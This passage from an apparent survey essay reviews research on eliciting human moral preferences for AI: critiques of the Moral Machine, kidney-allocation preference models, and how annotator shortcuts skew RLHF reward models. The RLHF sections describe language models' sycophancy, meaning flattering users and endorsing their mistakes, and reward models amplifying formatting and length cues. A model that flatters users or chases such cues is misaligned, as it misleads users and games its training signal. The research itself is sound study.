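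The reply also argues that people who think age should not count could have ignored it in the original survey. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. But age can be hard to ignore in an age scenario with no crossing signal, because the groups are the same size and the characters differ only in age. The only other things to go by are the car's course and, in some scenarios, who is inside it. Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that people given such a bare choice will use whatever feature might distinguish the options. On this view, the survey suggests to people that fitness or social status matters and then records their answers as evidence that it does.

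The best evidence in the reply comes from sliders that visitors could use after their 13 decisions. Each slider covered one dimension, and its midpoint meant equal treatment, with no mention of killing. The 585,531 users still showed clear preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving. It was also the most common for social status, even though the same users had tended to save high-status characters in the scenarios.

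The authors suggest that visitors have an implicit bias against low-status victims and would be unhappy to see cars act on it. If values are what people endorse on reflection, the effect of 0.35 for status is a poor guide to what visitors value.

Paulo and colleagues also have doubts about the sliders, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's earlier decisions, and people may not like to contradict themselves. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but this does not show that they reconsidered all nine.

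The equal option is ambiguous, since treating people equally could mean ignoring their characteristics and staying on course, or choosing at random. A car that chose at random between a larger and a smaller group would kill the larger one about half the time. When Bigman and Gray's first study asked about saving more lives or fewer, only 0.3% wanted to save fewer, but 39.7% chose equal treatment. Some of the people who chose it may not have thought through what it would involve.

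Under every method, most people want to save more lives and think gender should count for little or nothing. The results differ on age. The slider responses support favouring the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants rejected it. The reply concedes that people may have "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". If that is true of age, there is not yet a correct weight for any survey to recover.

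### Whether preferences should decide

Some critics would object to programming cars from the survey even if it measured preferences perfectly. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin titled their 2019 letter to *Nature* *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. Jaques's main objection is that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Swerving to avoid a baby and hitting an old person may seem right in a single crash, but if every car followed that rule, children could run around a supermarket car park safely while old people risked their lives by going shopping. A rule that sacrifices jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

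This ethical argument also suggests a testable prediction, that people would answer differently if they thought about rules instead of single crashes. The results so far are mixed. Bigman and Gray's participants mostly rejected a rule that favours the young, whereas users of the sliders, which also asked about general priorities, mostly kept it.

The philosopher John Harris is harsher in *The Immoral Machine* (2019). He takes the project to argue that if the public prefers cars to be programmed a certain way, it will accept cars programmed that way, and that programming them so is therefore morally permissible. He compares this to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. He also complains that visitors answer instantly and without relevant information, as if playing a computer game. Better surveys could address this second complaint, which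 is about measurement, but the first would still apply however carefully people answered.

Paulo and colleagues reply that majorities can be wrong, but so can moral philosophers, whose judgements also depend on the order and wording of the questions. They think public opinion should inform the law, provided there is some way to overrule a majority that wants to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons.

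LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, criticises researchers for using moral dilemmas as benchmarks that score a program by how often it agrees with the survey's answers. This score measures agreement with average opinion, not how ethical the program is. LaCroix adds that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. Philosophers compare pairs of dilemmas to find out which difference between them changes people's intuitions.

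Someone who thinks there are no moral facts might answer that public opinion is then the best available standard. LaCroix accepts this, but replies that researchers often present a measure of opinion as a measure of ethics. One of his examples is a 2018 proposal, by three Moral Machine researchers and others, to automate ethical decisions with a voting system based on the survey data.

Members of the Moral Machine team describe a smaller role for such surveys in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an article in *Behavioral Scientist*. They reject the idea that "what is popular is always right" and want surveys to inform policymakers about what the public thinks. This answers much of Harris's complaint and some of LaCroix's, but it makes measurement problems more important. LaCroix assumes that the survey records people's opinions. However, a policymaker who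 reads the effect of status as a public wish to save executives before homeless people would be misinformed about what the public thinks.

### Judging the machine or its programmers

Participants in the Moral Machine choose what the car should do. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether people give different answers when they think about whoever programmed the machine. In August 2025 they gave 1,002 American adults a variant of the trolley problem. A runaway mine train will kill the four miners on board unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions of this scenario and judged whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

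| Whom participants judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot much alike. This fits a 2025 report by Malle and colleagues, who found across 13 studies that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas. But Kneer and Viehoff found in 2025 that, when resources are scarce, people want AI systems to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit more often than they want humans to.

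Mentioning the engineers made participants less willing to sacrifice the one miner. Compared with the plain robot, the share who thought the train should be diverted was 10.4 percentage points lower when the description mentioned the robot's programming and 13.4 points lower for the engineers themselves. Both differences are statistically significant. The evidence that responses differed between the engineers and the repairman is weaker, because the gaps of about 8 points on both questions are borderline significant.

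Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Participants may accept a sacrifice in one emergency but object to making it a standing rule, which is close to Jaques's distinction between a person and a policy. Or they may object to leaving such a decision to a machine at all. In participants' written explanations, 12.4% of those who read about the programmed robot mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those who read about the plain robot. Chen and Xie sorted these explanations with a language model and treat the results as tentative.

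Either explanation would make it risky to program cars using people's answers about what a car should do. But the miners' dilemma is only one case, and all the participants were American. The descriptions also left open whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data. Chen and Xie suggest that people might judge explicit rules more strictly.

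## Learning the rule itself: kidney allocation

The Moral Machine recorded millions of choices but little about how people reached them. Researchers, most of them at Duke and Carnegie Mellon, have studied far fewer people much more closely. They asked people to explain how they would choose which of two patients should get a kidney, showed others the same pairs of patients on different days, and built a program to learn each person's rule from their answers.

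### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public. Participants imagined they were on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. They said which facts about a patient should count, then talked through three choices, each between two patients.

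Ten of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or in some other way did not weigh a feature in proportion to its size. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others gave weight to waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

Seven participants ignored features on which the two patients were close. One dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time and decided on years of life gained. Another worked down a ranked list of features, much as in take-the-best, but moved on from years of life to dependents whenever the years were close, not only when they were equal. Four participants gave the patients points. One counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, then added that dependents and years of life mattered more anyway.

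The explanations also show that similar rules can have different origins. One participant, who considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, said that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether one child is left or two, and was unsure about weighing one case against the other. This reasoning is closer to a moral view than to a way of saving time. Another participant, stuck on a difficult pair, chose by years of life gained "in a spot of indecisiveness". An additive model would turn both rules into weights and miss this difference in origin.

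Four participants changed their views during the interview. One of them first said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six participants were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted to know more about the patients.

When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that adding up weighted features came closest to their own. This is weak support for additive models, because the participants could say that one feature mattered more than another but not by how much, and half of them had explained their views in ways that a fixed weight per dependent or per year cannot express.

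### The same pair on another day

A program can learn someone's rule only if the person keeps to it. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do. They asked participants to choose which patient in a pair should get a kidney, for 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features shown in a different order.

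The larger of their two studies analysed answers from 52 people. People departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on three pairs that divided opinion. Only five people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs on average, not much more than the 73.4% for models of two different people.

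People may be less changeable than this suggests, because part of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to so few answers. To measure that part, the researchers simulated a person who always applies take-the-best without slips, considering the features in a fixed order. Models fitted to different sessions with this simulated person agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. So more than half of the disagreement between models of the same real person could arise even if people never changed their rule. Boerstler and colleagues treat the rest as evidence that people decide differently from one session to the next. But random slips, which the simulated person never made, would also lower agreement.

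*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people, eight features and three to five sessions. People changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time on average, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart.

Roughly half of the participants, those with the steadiest answers, relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and dropped features they still cared about, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A program trained on the last session would learn the simpler rule in either case. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that researchers can rarely tell from choices alone which explanation is right for a given person, even when they collect those choices over several days.

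### Editing the features, then adding them up

The interviews led Cousins and colleagues to design a model that leaves room for thresholds and similar rules. It handles a choice between two patients in three steps:

1. Edit each feature. The program replaces every value of a feature, such as "two dependents", with a score that it has learned from the person's earlier answers.
2. Add up each patient's scores.
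3. Convert the difference between the totals into a probability, using the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model.

Only the editing differs from person to person. Write h<sub>i</sub> for the editing rule for feature i, and A<sub>i</sub> for patient A's value on that feature. A's total score is then

$$S_A=\sum_i h_i(A_i)$$

Suppose the program has learned that someone gives a patient 2 points for having any dependents, 0.1 points for each year of life gained, and 1 point for more than six years on the waiting list. Patient A has one dependent, would gain twelve years of life, and has waited five years. Patient B has three dependents, would gain ten years of life, and has waited three years.

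| Feature | Patient A | A's score | Patient B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 1 | 2.0 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Years of life gained | 12 | 1.2 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Years waited | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.2 | | 3.0 |

A leads by 0.2 points, so the model predicts a 55% chance that the person chooses A. If the program had given 0.7 points for each dependent and kept the other scores the same, B would lead by 1.2 points and have a 77% chance of being chosen.

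The program looks for the scores that best predict the person's choices, but each feature's scores must either only rise or only fall as its value increases. It can also let one feature change how the others count. For example, years of life might matter only for patients without dependents.

Cousins and colleagues derive the model from a few assumptions, or axioms, about how people choose:

- The order in which the two patients appear makes no difference.
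- The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, some other patient exists against whom the first would have that chance.
- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

The first three axioms imply that every patient has a single overall score and that only the difference between two patients' scores matters. The fourth splits this score into one part per feature. A looser version of the fourth axiom lets some features affect how others count. The model is still additive, but the scores no longer have to be linear.

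### Tests on known rules and real people

Cousins and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated decision-makers, whose rules they wrote based on the interviewees' descriptions. Two worked down a ranked list of features, two added up points that depended on thresholds or other simplifications, and one used tallying. Each made 1,000 choices. The researchers then tested the method on 55 real participants from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues. They fitted each model to 70% of a person's answers and tested it on the rest.

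| Model | First study, 15 people | Second study, 40 people | Five simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited features | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model with a fixed weight per feature | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |

The new model predicted real people's choices no more than one percentage point better than the logistic model. Its main advantage was in describing how the simulated decision-makers chose. One of them gave a point for having dependents, a point for more than six years of waiting and a point for the larger gain in years of life, then added random noise. The learned scores rose sharply between no dependents and one, and again after six years of waiting. The logistic model drew straight lines through both steps, yet predicted almost as well, with 74% accuracy against 76%. (The noise meant that no model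 could do very well, since this decision-maker chose the other patient 16% of the time when one led by a point.)

For one real participant, the program found that the first dependent counted for much more than the second, that years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and that past crimes hardly mattered. The model correctly predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for the logistic model and 70% for the decision tree. The scores resemble what interviewees said about themselves, but Cousins and colleagues do not report asking this participant whether the scores were accurate.

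The scores do not show whether this participant cares how many children are affected. For people who work down a list, the apparent exchange rate between features still depends on the range of values in the survey.

### Rules that compare the patients feature by feature

The new model predicted better than the logistic model and the neural network for every simulated decision-maker except the one that used tallying. The axioms suggest why. Consider three patients:

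| Patient | Dependents | Years of life gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 15 | 3 |

Someone who tallies prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, by two features to one each time. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. The model scores each patient separately, but tallying depends on which patient is ahead on each feature.

The same problem arises with the interviewee who looked at dependents only when years of life were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and that one patient would gain 20 years and has no dependents, a second would gain 16 and has one, and a third would gain 12 and has two. The interviewee would choose the second over the first and the third over the second because of their dependents, but the first over the third because of the eight extra years of life. Interviewees commonly ignored small differences,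 so this is a gap in a method meant to capture the rules people describe.

Cousins and colleagues accept that real choices sometimes break their axioms. They present the axioms as describing the process a person would ideally follow, and ask whether a program built on them learns people's actual decision process or an idealised version of it. Choosing between the two involves a normative assumption, since the idealised version treats circular choices as mistakes. Someone who thinks that a two-year difference should never decide who gets a kidney might not agree that they are mistakes.

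### Choosing questions on which rules disagree

Random pairs of patients are an inefficient way to tell rules apart, because many rules give the same answer for most pairs. If one patient is ahead on everything, all the rules favor that patient. A researcher with a list of candidate rules can instead look for pairs where the rules give different answers.

The patients in the worked example make a good first question. For a second, suppose that A has no dependents and B has one, with everything else unchanged. Two answers are then enough to separate four rules:

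| Rule | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best, with dependents first | B | B |
| Any dependents, then years of life gained | A | B |
| Tallying | A | A |
| Additive, with 3 points per dependent and 1 per year gained or waited | B | A |

Like take-the-best, an additive model that gives enough weight to dependents, such as 10 points each, would choose B both times. Circular choices are more decisive, because someone who reliably chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in the tallying example rules out every additive model, whatever its weights. Such choices also rule out strict take-the-best, which never produces circles when the order of the features is fixed.

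People answer inconsistently, so the questions have to be repeated. Suppose someone departs from their rule 13% of the time on difficult pairs. One answer then favours a rule that predicts it over a rule that predicts the opposite by 0.87 to 0.13, or about 7 to 1. Three matching answers raise the ratio to about 300 to 1 if the slips are independent.

A program can also use active learning, which means choosing each question based on earlier answers. One method chooses the pair for which the current model's prediction is least certain, and another chooses the pair for which plausible models' predictions differ most. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested both on simulated people. When the program's models were too far from the person's real rule, for example when it fitted linear models to someone who used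 a decision tree, the chosen questions worked no better than random ones. Active learning can therefore help to find the right rule only if the candidates include something close to it, and interviews are one way to identify candidates.

The questions may also influence which rule people use. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes experiments in which people's choice of heuristic depended on how the task was set up. People who knew how the features ranked in importance, but not whether each one counted for or against an option, based their decisions on a single feature. A survey that reveals the ranking might therefore encourage the rule it is meant to detect.

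### Response times and what people look at

Response times can separate rules that predict the same choice. Suppose patient A has one more dependent, but patient B would gain many more years of life and has waited longer. Someone who puts dependents first can answer quickly, while someone who weighs everything may find the choice close and answer slowly. Now suppose the patients differ only in waiting time, by six years. The person who weighs everything sees a clear winner, but the person who considers one feature at a time has to get past two ties before reaching waiting time. The two rules therefore predict opposite patterns of fast and slow answers in these cases, though they might not in a survey that wasn't designed to tell them apart.

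In existing data from Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer on any of the three pairs that divided opinion. On one pair, these departures took 13.7 seconds on average, and the usual answers took 9.1. The two patients in each of these pairs differed on all five features, so a strict user of take-the-best would have decided by the first feature every time, with no reason to hesitate or switch. The people who hesitated and switched were probably doing something else, such as weighing the features or struggling to choose a rule.

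Cousins and colleagues included one model that uses response times. It assumes that people accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, so close calls take longer. It predicted 89% of choices in the first study and 88% in the second, no better than the logistic model. Response times could still be informative, because the test measured only how well the model predicted choices, and two rules can predict the same choices but differ in timing.

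None of these kidney studies recorded what people looked at. A survey could do this by tracking eye movements, or by covering each value until the participant clicks on it. If someone uncovers only the number of dependents before choosing, they cannot be weighing years of life for that pair. These records would be less useful for detecting thresholds, because a person has to see the number of dependents whether they count them or only check for any. People may also look at a feature without it affecting their choice. Having to click to see each value might lead people to use simpler rules than they otherwise would.

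### Asking about trade-offs, doubts and reasons

To ask about trade-offs more directly, Keswani and colleagues suggest describing two patients with one value missing and asking people to fill it in so that they would rank the patients equally. A researcher could ask how many more years of life a patient without dependents would have to gain to match a parent. Someone who weighs the two features can name a number, while someone who always puts dependents first can say that no number is high enough. However, earlier research on economic choices found that this method and direct choices can imply different preferences, so the person might have made up the number when asked.

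Another option is to let people say that they cannot decide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities that may conflict, such as saving the most people and saving one's own family. A forced choice hides the conflict, and people may answer by using a rule of thumb or picking arbitrarily. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. This option might also have identified the interviewee who fell back on years of life only because the decision was so hard.

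Flanigan and Si prove that choices between two patients cannot reveal certain priorities about a decision rule as a whole, such as avoiding disproportionate harm to one group. Several of the kidney interviewees worried that favouring parents would be unfair to people without children. If someone cares about how many kidneys childless patients receive overall, their answer about a single pair may not reveal it. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities and using the answers to interpret their choices.

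People's reports can be wrong too. After the last session of the study in *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. In the models fitted to their choices, participants with the steadiest answers tended to rely on few features, but they still rated many as influential. The gap between ratings and models was larger for them than for other participants, although the difference was only borderline significant.

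They may not have known how they were choosing. Or they may have named the features they cared about, including some their rule left out, in which case the ratings reflected their values better than their rule. Part of the gap could also come from the fitted models, which give little weight to features a person checks only to break ties.

A researcher could follow up on such a gap by showing the participant the recovered rule and a pair where it ignores something they had called important. If they would still want a hospital to follow the rule, that is some evidence that they endorse it, though people can endorse a rule they know is a shortcut. If not, the program may have described their choices correctly but still learned the wrong rule to act on.

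## What annotators' quick judgements put into RLHF data

The kidney researchers could ask people how they chose and show them the same patients again. An annotator who compares a language model's answers usually sees each pair once and just clicks on the better answer. It's unclear from the click whether the annotator went by a surface cue, such as length or bold text, and whether they had a stable preference between the answers. These are separate questions, because someone who always picks the longer answer is consistent, and someone who weighs the content carefully may still choose differently next week.

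Some people choose between answers faster than they can read them. In a public test described in *RSI Arena* (2026), visitors put questions to two anonymous language models and voted for the better answer. The organisers rejected 23% of 1,685 votes after checks that included whether the voter had enough time to read both answers. In a later round they rejected 9%.

### Length and formatting

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a score for each language model and a weight for each feature of presentation. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which raises an even chance to 54%. Headers and lists had smaller effects.

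These cues tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length, vocabulary and sentence structure to the model, the figure for bold text fell to 11%, and the figure for length was 8%.

Bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning the vote among people who voted after a single exchange, but only 7% higher odds among those who continued the conversation before voting. This is weak evidence that looks matter most in a quick judgement, because people chose whether to continue.

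The effects are larger in some other datasets. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to find how paired answers differ, then estimated how each difference affects an answer's chance of winning when both answers are the same length. On Chatbot Arena, another public voting site, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, though an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

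People prefer longer answers less strongly than is often assumed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic released in 2022, the chosen answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that annotators tend to favour the longer answer when the difference in length is moderate and the shorter one when it is very large.

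### Confident tone and agreement with the user

Whether a confident tone helps an answer win depends on the setting. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. In PRISM, a dataset in which people discuss contested topics such as abortion with language models, asserting definitive opinions lowered the win rate by 8 points, and refusing to give any opinion lowered it by 14.

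The HH-RLHF figure combines admitting doubt with failing to answer, and annotators may have objected only to the lack of an answer. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise any admission of doubt.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people rely too much on confidently worded answers in every language tested. It measured whether people trusted an answer, which is different from preferring it to another.

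Researchers have focused most on agreement with the user, because language models tend to flatter users and endorse their mistakes, a tendency called sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether annotators reward sycophancy. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and score how far each answer sided with the user. On a set of test examples, the model's judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's about 92% of the time.

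The table gives the percentage of pairs in which annotators chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| What the user claimed | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

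The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is harmless, since an answer should agree with a user who is right. The 23.4-point preference for agreeing with invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena is more worrying. Visitors there vote on answers in their own conversations, so the person an answer flatters also judges it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's task may have made its annotators think more about values.

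When users in a dataset are mostly right, annotators may reward agreement because the users' claims are true. The reward model can then learn to reward agreement itself, even when the user is wrong.

People may also like warmth more than agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

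### What reward models exaggerate

A reward model can turn a mild human tendency into a strong one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three people per pair, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

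On average across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the response with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model favoured it (+0.36). Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness. Lists were the exception, because people and reward models both clearly preferred them.

Part of the explanation is in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train these reward models, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. When only one answer contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can use even a slight imbalance like this to improve its predictions.

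*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows that a small share of false labels can bias a reward model towards a format. The researchers added false labels to a set of 71,600 comparisons. In 0.7% of the pairs, the label favoured a bold version of an answer over the plain version, and in 1.4% it favoured a list. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model trained on this data preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The model could fit the false bold labels only by rewarding the format, because the answers in those pairs were otherwise identical.

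The same happens with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards longer responses in preference data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in recent reward models, including some that their developers had trained to have no length bias.

A reward model can also predict people's choices correctly but learn the wrong reason for them. Movva and colleagues found that mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate in Community Alignment by 34 points. Most of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that they disliked the topic because it had little to do with the user's question. A reward model that learned to penalize mentions of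 sustainability in general would also mark down answers to questions where the topic is relevant.

### When a cue tracks quality

Choosing an answer by its length or layout can be reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a paper about removing length bias, acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers, which are naturally longer. In the French votes, one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among short answers, but only 6% higher odds among long ones. People who wanted a complete answer would choose roughly this way.

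Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether presentation had distracted voters from quality. If it had, removing its effect should bring the ranking of language models closer to rankings from tests of ability. For 38 models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, had a correlation of 0.72 with the raw votes, 0.70 with votes adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 with votes also adjusted for length and language. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they tried, although none of the differences was statistically clear.

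This comparison cannot show why people vote as they do, because better models may also use more formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of formatting from that of quality by keeping the content nearly fixed, and people still preferred lists. They may have had a good reason, since a list can be easier to read and use.

A good cue may stop working once a program is trained to produce it. When people guessed which German city was larger, a football team was a useful clue partly because nobody was founding teams in small towns to influence the guesses. If length earns reward, RLHF will make a language model write longer answers whether or not they contain more information. An annotator can therefore be right to judge answers by length even though the reward model is wrong to treat length as what the annotator wants.

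### How a shared shortcut shifts the reward

Suppose two answers are equally good by the annotators' own standards, but one is a list. Without a shortcut, annotators choose each answer half the time, and the fitted difference in reward is zero. Now suppose that half of the judgements come from people in a hurry who always pick the list, while the other half still split evenly. The list wins 75% of the time, and with β set to 1 the Bradley-Terry model gives

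$$r(\text{list}) - r(\text{plain}) = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$$

The model has no term for hurry, so it counts the shortcut as extra value in the list. Collecting more data only narrows the confidence interval around this inflated value. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.65 to 1.55, and with 10,000 it runs from 1.05 to 1.14. If the hurried annotators had picked at random, the estimate would have converged to zero.

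The shortcut can also reverse a real difference. If the plain answer were better by 1 point, careful annotators would choose the list 27% of the time. If half of the judgements were made in a hurry, annotators would choose the list 63% of the time, and its fitted reward would be 0.55 higher than the plain answer's.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the general argument. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the chance that annotators choose an answer under normal conditions, f the share of judgements made under some other condition, and δ the change in the chance under that condition. The rate in the data is then

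$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

In the example, p<sub>0</sub>, f and δ are all 0.5. The number of annotators does not appear in the formula, so hiring more of them under the same conditions does not remove the shift, though independent errors that point in different directions do cancel out.

Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes the estimate less precise but does not change the average shift.

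Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that annotators who spend long hours on distressing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. They present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and have not measured the effect in RLHF data. The arithmetic does not depend on that hypothesis and applies equally when annotators choose by a rule of thumb.

Reinforcement learning can then magnify the error. In the ideal case, raising one answer's reward by Δr relative to another's multiplies the odds of producing it over the other by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original language model. With the difference of 1.1 and a λ of 0.5, the odds of writing the list increase about ninefold.

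The example is more extreme than the effects researchers have measured. The 19% higher odds for bold text correspond to a reward difference of 0.17, and the 65.5% choice rate for structured answers corresponds to a difference of 0.64. Part of each difference may also reflect real quality.

### Scoring the same answer twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations lack even the stability of a shortcut, which gives the same result each time. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold or made up a preference when asked.

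Researchers looked for near-duplicate items that the same person had scored twice on a 100-point scale, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. The overall rate is presumably lower because people who scored many pairs were more consistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent, and the median annotator's rate was 37%.

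The PluriHarms rate probably overstates the problem. It is based on seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful. On the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, then gave 0 to a reworded version.

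Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the prompt and the answer were identical, and judged that in 25 of them the annotator had no real preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, the annotator seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because neutrality seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed four cases to mistakes in doing the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

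They selected these 25 cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases don't show how common empty answers are overall. Scores also change more easily than choices. The person who gave the greeting 10 and then 100 might have preferred it to a rude reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

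### Consistent annotators and stricter ones

Random inconsistency matters more when it doesn't average out, and in PluriHarms it didn't. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

This shows that the choice of annotators affects the result, but it doesn't show which group has better judgement. Someone who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for part of the 13 points. Selecting for consistency could also favour annotators who follow a rule of thumb, such as calling anything that mentions a reactor harmful.

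Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers check for unstable answers by repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or asking about several items that involve the same value. If an annotator's answers vary wildly and the item gives no basis for a preference, the researchers would exclude or downweight those answers. If the answers depend on wording, they would improve the question and interpret the results with caution.

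None of these checks would reveal that two annotators understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and the other may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply their own reading consistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer statistical model, such as one that gives each annotator a separate error rate, would not take care of the noise, because it still assumes a preference behind each answer and some answers contain no information about values. In their result on harm, the errors also lean in one direction.

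Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, so carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits also explained little of it. They suggest that developers could limit the cost of repeated questions by repeating only a small subset. The main gap in their case is that they leave open whether filtering annotators in this way produces better reward models.

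### Choices that people did not notice were swapped

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly annotators hold to their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed them the selected answer on a new page and asked for a reason. Four times per person, Wu instead showed the rejected answer and presented it as their choice.

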